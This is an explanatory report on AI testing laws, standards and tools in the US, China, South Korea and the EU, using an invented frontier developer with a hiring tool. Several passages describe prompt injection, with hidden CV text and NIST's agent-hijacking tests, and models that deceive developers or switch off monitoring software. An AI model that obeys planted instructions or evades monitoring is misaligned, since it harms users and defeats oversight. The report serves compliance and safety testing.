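# Government AI testing requirements and the industry tools used to meet them

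## Who sets the rules, who builds the tests, and what the terms mean

AI testing requirements are the laws, official recommendations and agreements through which governments ask developers to check how an AI system behaves. They cover products ranging from general chatbots to software that sorts job applications. Most require or recommend testing, but few specify which test to use. Companies, nonprofits, universities and a few government institutes write most of the tests and the software that runs them. Anyone who has to show that a system met a requirement, or judge someone else's claim that it did, therefore has to connect a legal text to a test that the lawmakers may never have seen.

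### Laws, standards, frameworks and tools

A company preparing to release an AI product will come across four kinds of material, often in the same sales brochure. They differ mainly in who writes them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Kind | Example | Who produces it | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that requires testing | The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI | Legislators | Fines and other penalties |
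| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI | A committee of an international standards body | None, unless a law or contract makes it binding |
| Voluntary framework | The AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US standards agency | None, unless another rule refers to it |
| Testing tool | Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models | The UK government's AI Security Institute | None, if the company can test adequately without it |

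Legislators and customers can change the last column. A bank may refuse to buy from a supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a legislature may offer a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for companies that followed a named framework. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a particular model passed a particular test, because the standard deals with matters such as who is responsible for an AI system and how the organisation reviews its risks.

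### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Some specialists use the word more narrowly. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) quote a definition that covers only tests meant to warn before a model reaches a dangerous capability. The broad sense fits the law better, because software that ranks job applicants also needs evaluating, even though it isn't expected to develop dangerous capabilities.

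El Filali and Bedar also separate evaluation from risk assessment. A risk assessment is a forecast that lists the harms a system might cause, with their likelihood and severity, and sets out what the organisation will accept. An evaluation is an experiment that checks whether the predicted failures occur, how often and under which conditions. Without an evaluation, a company knows little beyond what it is worried about. It also needs the risk assessment to decide which test scores should stop a release.

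A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. For the applicant-ranking software, it might be a thousand pairs of invented CVs, each pair identical except for the applicant's name, and a rule that counts how often the software ranks the two CVs in a pair differently.

Red teaming is an attempt, by people or software, to make a system fail or misbehave. For example, a red teamer might hide white text in a CV that instructs the software reading it to put that applicant first. NIST's testing centre has run a larger version of this attack on an AI agent, a system that uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps. The centre built an imitation office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files generated by language models, and measured how easily planted instructions could hijack the agent. NIST (2026) described this work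 in a March briefing, along with an automated system that searches for successful attacks by keeping the most effective ones and varying them.

An evaluation harness is the software that feeds tests to a model, records its answers and scores them. A faulty harness can make a capable model look incapable.

TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) is NIST's umbrella term for checking AI systems. In ordinary engineering usage, verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose. The applicant-ranking software could pass verification by ranking every CV according to the criteria its designers wrote down, but fail validation because those criteria do not predict who does the job well.

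### The official bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, has measured this kind of technology since the late 1960s, when it began evaluating automated fingerprint identification. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* counts hundreds of evaluations since then, covering thousands of systems. NIST also helps write voluntary standards. It is currently working on a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), an early text that it intends to give to standards bodies to develop. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that a task group of the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations, is working on the draft.

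NIST's centre for testing advanced AI is on its third name. The Commerce Department created it in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Writing the next day, Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis moving from safety to secure innovation. A week before the announcement, Lutnick had said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

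On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre was renamed as a result, and by 12 October Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI, and it exempted existing rules, contracts and grants, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. "SI" in a recent NIST document therefore means what "AI" meant in an older one. Readers will see both terms, since some federal agencies were still using "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

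The centre's written mission changed little with its new name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats, almost word for word, the 2025 duties that ETCentric quoted, with SI in place of AI. The centre is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for backdoors, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last duty is unusual for a testing laboratory and is relevant to companies that sell in Europe.

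The centre's position within government is less settled than its mission. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Later that month, however, the centre released a draft for public comment, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example in a task related to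 making a weapon.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British counterpart, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It tests frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models, and has run several assessments with the American centre.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that do similar work, with the aim of strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. The American centre founded it in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus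 Areas* (2026) presented the list as a preliminary consensus.

Two committees write the technical standards that matter most here. SC 42, the AI committee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards to support the EU AI Act.

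None of these six bodies can order a company to test anything. NIST and the two committees write documents that companies may adopt, the Network publishes shared advice, and the American and British testers generally see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. JTC 21's standards come closest to having legal force. Once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes that the company meets the duties the standard covers. The company may still choose another way to comply. Legislatures can compel testing, as can the regulators and courts that enforce their laws and, in a more limited way, customers who write testing into their contracts.

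### Who builds the tests

Even the government's testers rely on outsiders for much of their material. In its March briefing, NIST listed research agreements that give its centre access to private benchmarks and other data. The partners included the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the research institute RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, the data company Scale AI, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In October 2026, Scale published DualChem, a benchmark intended to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

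Governments build some tests themselves. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a NIST programme that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. But a developer looking for a test of a particular risk will more often find one from a company, university or nonprofit, and sometimes the only test available will be one it wrote itself.

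### Why lawmakers leave the choice of test open

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not list them. El Filali and Bedar find the same lack of specifics in the United States. NIST's framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but does not define how much testing is enough. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI evidence ties credibility to the context of use and sets no fixed performance thresholds.

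They say this is because evaluation is technical, changes quickly and depends heavily on how a system is built, so a detailed rule would soon be obsolete. The history of benchmarks supports this. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, was for some years a standard measure of a model's knowledge, but El Filali and Bedar already describe it as effectively solved. If the European Union had written MMLU into the AI Act in 2024, the law would now require an exam that no longer distinguishes between leading models. The systems being tested have also changed. A chatbot's answer can be marked right or wrong, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and an evaluator has to judge whether it behaved acceptably throughout and would do so again on another run.

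The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer often decides what counts as adequate testing. Suppose two developers must check whether their models could help someone make a chemical weapon. One runs a multiple-choice quiz overnight, while the other spends months comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who do not. Both can report that they evaluated the model for chemical risk, and a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which test each one ran.

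Self-certification also exists in the car industry. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. American carmakers then certify their own vehicles against those standards. But the government wrote the carmakers' test, whereas an AI developer may choose the test, set the pass mark and grade the result. A phrase like "state of the art" gives a regulator grounds to object to a weak choice, though usually only after the developer has made it. El Filali and Bedar want evaluation results to be auditable, and they count the test suites, thresholds and grading logic as part of a system's compliance evidence. That would at least let an outsider see which of the two chemical tests a company had run.

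### An invented company and its questions

Consider a company that trains a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and sells in both the United States and the European Union. It also offers a hiring tool, built on the model, that ranks job applicants. The company is invented, but its position is a realistic one. Its model may fall under laws about severe risks, some of which apply only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power, and its hiring tool may fall under quite separate laws about discrimination and employment. Before it can show that it tested both products as required, it has to answer these questions:

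1. Which testing laws apply to the model and to the hiring tool outside the European Union?
2. What does the EU AI Act require for each of them, and by when?
3. Which voluntary frameworks are worth following, and has any law or contract given them legal force?
4. How can its engineers turn a phrase such as "state of the art" into a test with defined tasks, a scoring rule and a pass mark?
5. Which existing tools can run that test, and where will it have to build its own?
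6. How should it run the test so that someone else could rely on the result?
7. Should it give government testers access to the model before release, and on what terms?
8. Which independent evaluators or auditors should check its work, and how much do they need to see?
9. How good is the evidence that the official rules and the industry's tools do what their makers intend?

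## Working out which testing laws apply outside the European Union

The invented company can settle its first question by asking six things about every law it comes across:

1. Whom does the law cover?
2. What threshold brings a company or a model within it?
3. From what date does it apply?
4. What must the company test?
5. What must it publish or report, and to whom?
6. What is the penalty?

The hardest question is usually what the company must test. Some laws require a company to run tests. Others require it to publish and follow its own plan for managing risks, which normally includes tests. Under the second kind of law, a company is in breach if it skips a test it promised, but perhaps not if its plan never included the test.

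The US federal government has no general testing law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to publish safety policies and follow them. China's rules for public chatbots come much closer to requiring tests directly, and even specify the number of test questions. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess risks but lets them choose the method.

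### Whom the three state laws cover

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, so summaries written in 2025 describe a text that never took effect. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

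The three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with annual gross revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer. Nearly all the duties that involve testing fall on large frontier developers.

The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training applied to a finished model. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. California and New York also cover a developer as soon as it starts training with the intention of using that much computing power, so its engineers need an estimate before the run begins.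 A firm that lightly adapts another company's model is probably not covered, because both states' definitions are based on the computing power that the firm itself has used or intends to use.

Revenue is the combined total for the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. A laboratory with almost no sales can therefore be a large frontier developer if a big company controls it.

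Where a model is used matters more than where its developer is headquartered. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. The invented company sells across the United States, so it should assume that all three laws apply to it. For the rest of this section, we assume that it used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model. That much computation and its $600 million in revenue make it a large frontier developer in all three states.

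### What the state laws say about testing

The central duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. This is the law's name for a safety framework, the developer's own document on how it tests for and limits severe risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, and three of them concern testing:

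- "defining and assessing thresholds" that show whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- "reviewing assessments" when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively inside the company
- "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks"

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. An engineer will want at least one group of tests for each of the three. Because the definition leaves out information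 that people could easily find elsewhere, the engineer will also want the weapons tests to compare the model's help with what a person could learn from public sources.

The law does not explicitly require any of those tests, but a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large frontier developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". In practice, then, a large developer must assess its model somehow, but it chooses the method, the pass mark and the amount of outside help, and can apparently use no outside evaluators at all.

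Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run a three-month biology trial with novice volunteers before every release, and another promises only "appropriate biological evaluations". If both run only a multiple-choice quiz, the first has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the second can argue that it complied. The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove specific promises, which are also what would make the framework useful to outsiders.

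Several provisions have the opposite effect. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would therefore learn if a developer dropped its volunteer trial, although it might learn only afterwards.

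New York's list of topics is nearly identical, but its wording is a little stricter. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The promise of "appropriate biological evaluations" would be harder to defend in New York, though no court has yet said how much detail is enough. New York also left out California's statement that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match industry best practice.

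The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again uses the term "approaches". It also requires developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

In California, this restraint was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for recommendations. SB 53 grew out of their report. A California State Assembly analysis described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", and as relying on transparency to ensure safety.

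### Dates, reports and penalties

According to Greenberg Traurig's alert *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its main duties start in 2028. The statute delays the framework and the audit until 2028 but does not delay incident reports or transparency reports, so both kinds of report appear to start in 2027. A large developer releasing a model in 2027 would therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. The invented company avoids this problem because California already requires it to have a framework.

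New York and Illinois also require registration, which California does not. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. The statement lasts up to two years in New York and one in Illinois. A late filing costs $1,000 a day. New York's Department of Financial Services has opened registration, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

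A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models inside the company. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries matter because a transparency report is due only when a model is released, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months before then.

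California, New York and Illinois require all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

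Testing can reveal one kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The laws exempt deception that happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". For example, the exemption covers a model that switches off its monitoring software when a red team deliberately tempts it to. If the model does the same thing during an ordinary coding test, the company may have to report it within 72 hours. The test log therefore needs to record the purpose of each test, and the company should write that down before the run.

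The maximum penalties are small compared with the revenue threshold. California's is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois set $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the invented company, $1 million is about 0.17% of a year's revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clauses for failing to publish, failing to report or breaking a framework apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have some duties that carry no fine.

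California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. New York's act contains no such protection, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, although the same alert describes these requirements as going beyond California's law. Law firm summaries are useful for finding relevant laws, but their details need to be checked against the statutes.

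The company can write one framework for all three states because the ten topics match. The framework should be as detailed as New York requires, and the company should meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere and make its summaries machine-readable. It should also check the rules every year. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions that contain the thresholds. New York's new AI office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

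### The hiring tool

The company cannot learn from any of this whether its hiring tool treats applicants fairly. A tool that wrongly rejects thousands of qualified women does great harm, but that harm does not fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes the clearest American duty to test such a tool for bias. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark. The duty falls on the employer that uses the tool, so the invented company will encounter it through customers, who will ask for an audit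 or for the data to carry one out.

### China: a standard with question counts and pass marks

China's rule is much more specific. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and keeps that document's numerical tests. A provider must build its own banks of test questions, draw samples from them and reach fixed rates.

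| What the provider checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether generated content is acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions for each review method: people, keywords and classifier software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the service refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
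| Whether the training data are acceptable | Not applicable | 4,000 items for people to review; 10% of the data for keywords or classifiers | At least 96% acceptable under human review; at least 98% under the automated methods |

The content questions must cover 31 listed risks, ranging from subverting state power and harming China's image to discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Much of the list concerns political control of speech. The American frontier laws do not address this and focus on catastrophic harm, which is not the main concern of the Chinese standard.

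On the two refusal tests, each with a minimum sample of 300 questions, a service must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the legitimate ones. A chatbot that refused everything would score 100% on the first test but fail the second, because it would also refuse harmless questions about Chinese history or culture.

The standard is formally voluntary, as the "T" in its name stands for *tuijian*, "recommended", but it is hard to avoid because of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. These rules require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. Providers file through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator,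 and must include an assessment against the standard's requirements. Officials can put questions to the service themselves before they accept the filing. A provider would not be fined just for ignoring the standard, but it would struggle to complete the filing it needs to launch.

A regulator can check compliance with these numbers far more easily than compliance with an American framework. A company that samples 200 questions instead of 300 has failed to meet the standard, with no dispute over what "appropriate" means. But the provider writes the questions, so two services could both score 95% even if one used blunt requests that any filter would catch and the other used the disguised requests that real users try. A 90% pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, which may be tolerable if they are rude remarks but would be alarming if they were working instructions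 for a weapon.

### South Korea: a duty to assess, with a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for the largest systems apply when a system meets three conditions set in the act's enforcement decree: its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations, it uses the most advanced technology, and its risks could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These duties have no revenue threshold.

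A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act itself imposes the duty to assess risks, whereas the American laws impose it through a document the developer writes. The act does not specify a test or a passing score.

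The act classifies hiring as a "high-impact" use, which brings separate duties on risk management, explanation, human oversight and record-keeping. Providers of high-impact systems must also try to assess the effects on people's basic rights beforehand, but they are not obliged to carry out the assessment.

The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a breach, and a company that disobeys faces a modest fine of up to 30 million won (around $20,000). The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The act can apply to foreign companies whose systems affect users in South Korea, so the invented company would need to review it before accepting Korean customers.

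### The federal position in the United States

No general US federal statute requires a company to test an AI model before releasing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, describes such a requirement as an option lawmakers might consider. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, only invites developers to offer their models for government review. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the order expressly creates no licence or clearance requirement. The administration can still act against a particular model. It required Anthropic to suspend access to one with advanced hacking abilities, according to the same briefing.

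Several proposals would change this. The most relevant to the company's hiring tool is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), which has not become law. The Congressional Research Service cites it as an example of a bill that would require evaluation before deployment.

The main bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, federally licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess whether the frameworks of "very large frontier developers" adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict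 a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, according to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override state laws that impose new substantive duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their powers in areas such as consumer protection and the protection of minors.

That would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois now require of frontier developers. Their duties would not necessarily be lighter, because a regulator that can halt a model and an outside body that judges whether a framework is good enough would both go beyond anything in SB 53. The invented company might not need the outside assessments, though, because the bill requires them only for a tier of developers with higher revenue and development spending than ordinary large developers.

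The bill grew out of a wider discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which its two lead sponsors had released in June. The draft would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

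Senate negotiators have been drafting their own bill. It would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would be unwise for a company to delay its New York registration in the hope of a federal override.

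The administration has also challenged state law in court. Pillsbury reported in June that the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That dispute is more relevant to the hiring tool than to the frontier model, and it does not suspend the three frontier laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, but that provision has no effect until a conflicting federal law exists.

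### What the invented company owes

The company's position on the assumed figures, $600 million in revenue and 2 × 10^26 training operations, is as follows.

| Law | Does it apply? | Duty to test | Duty to publish or report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Only through its own framework; it must assess catastrophic risk but chooses how | Framework, report at each release, internal-use summaries, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
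| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a framework written "in detail" | As in California, plus registration; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, in stages from 1 January 2027 | As in California, with the framework and a yearly audit from 2028 | As in New York, with machine-readable summaries | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
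| New York City, Local Law 144 | Indirectly, through employers that use the hiring tool | Yearly independent bias audit | The employer publishes a summary | $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones |
| US federal law | No general testing statute | None | None | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Only if it serves Korean users | Assess risks throughout the system's life, if the model meets all the conditions | Results to the ministry | 30 million won for disobeying an order |
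| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Only if it offers a public service there | Fixed question banks, samples and pass marks | Assessment submitted with the filing | No fine under the standard; the launch is at risk |

The company's duties under the three state frontier laws depend on two numbers.

| | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue of $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute above 10^26** | All the frontier duties | A basic transparency report, incident reports and no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; no framework and no duty to publish risk assessments |
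| **Training compute of 10^26 or less** | None of the frontier duties | None of the frontier duties |

Suppose a company's revenue falls from $600 million in 2026 to $480 million in 2027. Because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, the company remains a large frontier developer throughout 2027 and drops out of the category in 2028. It would then not be covered when the Illinois framework and audit duties begin. If a larger company bought it, the combined revenue could bring it back into the category.

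If revenue stayed at $600 million but the company had trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations, none of the three frontier laws would apply, even if the model were as capable as a rival's trained with twice the computing power. They would apply if later training added more than 2 × 10^25 operations. The hiring tool's status under New York City's law would not change in either case, because that law depends on how an employer uses the tool and has no threshold for computing power or the developer's revenue.

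## Meeting the testing duties of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the invented company's two products under different rules. The frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models, and the company must already evaluate it. A voluntary code of practice explains how to test such models. The hiring tool is a high-risk system, the Act's category for AI in listed sensitive uses, and its testing duties start in December 2027. European standards should eventually explain how to test high-risk systems, but they are late.

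### The duty to evaluate the model

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is therefore covered by the European law but by none of the three state laws. The invented company's model, at 2 × 10^26, is at twenty times the European threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, which for a planned training run of this size usually means before or soon after training begins.

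Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include documented adversarial testing, also called red teaming.

The EU AI Act's duty to do adversarial testing is more direct than any duty in the American state laws. A provider that did no adversarial testing would be in breach even if it had never promised to do any.

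The wording presupposes that standardised protocols exist. A few months after the Act became law, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found no standards to promote the quality or legitimacy of such evaluations. The Commission's first request for European AI standards covered high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, so a code of practice filled the gap.

### From a list of risks to a release decision

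The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts, applies only to models with systemic risk. That month CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test these models.

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a safety framework. It must then complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the steps:

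1. Identify the systemic risks. The signatory draws up its own list and adds four that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. Write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.
3. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations together with incident records, forecasts and expert opinion, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
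4. Compare the result with risk tiers that the signatory defined beforehand.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards or restrict the model, and assess it again.

To test for cyberattack risk, the invented company might use a scenario in which a moderately skilled criminal group uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The engineers divide the attack into tasks: finding a way in, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one machine to the next. They build a practice network and let the model attack it many times.

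Suppose the framework places a model in the third tier if it completes the whole intrusion in at least 50% of attempts, and this model succeeds in 41%. That is below the threshold, but the Code requires a safety margin for abilities the test failed to bring out, abilities that emerge later, and safeguards that users may get around. If the company has found that better tools and prompts can add 12 percentage points, the realistic figure is 53%. The company should then treat the model as third-tier and apply the safeguards it planned for that tier.

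The Code doesn't set the numbers, so the company chose the 50% and the 12 points itself. The Code calls for measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and for written reasons.

The Code accepts a wide range of evaluation methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and uplift studies with human volunteers. Signatories can also use stand-in tasks for subjects too sensitive to test directly, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait to study it. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of tasks cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to look for.

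The company must test its model repeatedly, not just once before launch. The framework must specify trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users, at which the company runs quicker, usually automated, evaluations. The company must also repeat the full assessment if its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. For example, a company that judged its model safe on the assumption that users could not connect it to hacking tools must repeat the assessment if it later adds that feature.

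The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees much more of this work than the public does. Signatories send it the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it and, before releasing a model, a Model Report on the risks, tests and safeguards. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to reduce risk.

### What the Code asks of each evaluation

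Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov and colleagues had proposed the same three criteria, along with a fourth, in 2024.

Internal validity means the result is true of the test itself. If the harness cuts the model off after ten minutes, a low score on the practice network may reflect the time limit rather than the model's ability. External validity means the result carries over outside the test. Results on an undefended practice network are a poor guide to how the model would perform against a hospital with a security team. Reproducibility means another team using the same model, tasks and settings would get much the same result.

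These words can be interpreted in many ways. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) turns them into suggested practices for designing, setting up, running and documenting an evaluation. A company can use that list to explain its choices to the AI Office, although RAND calls it preliminary.

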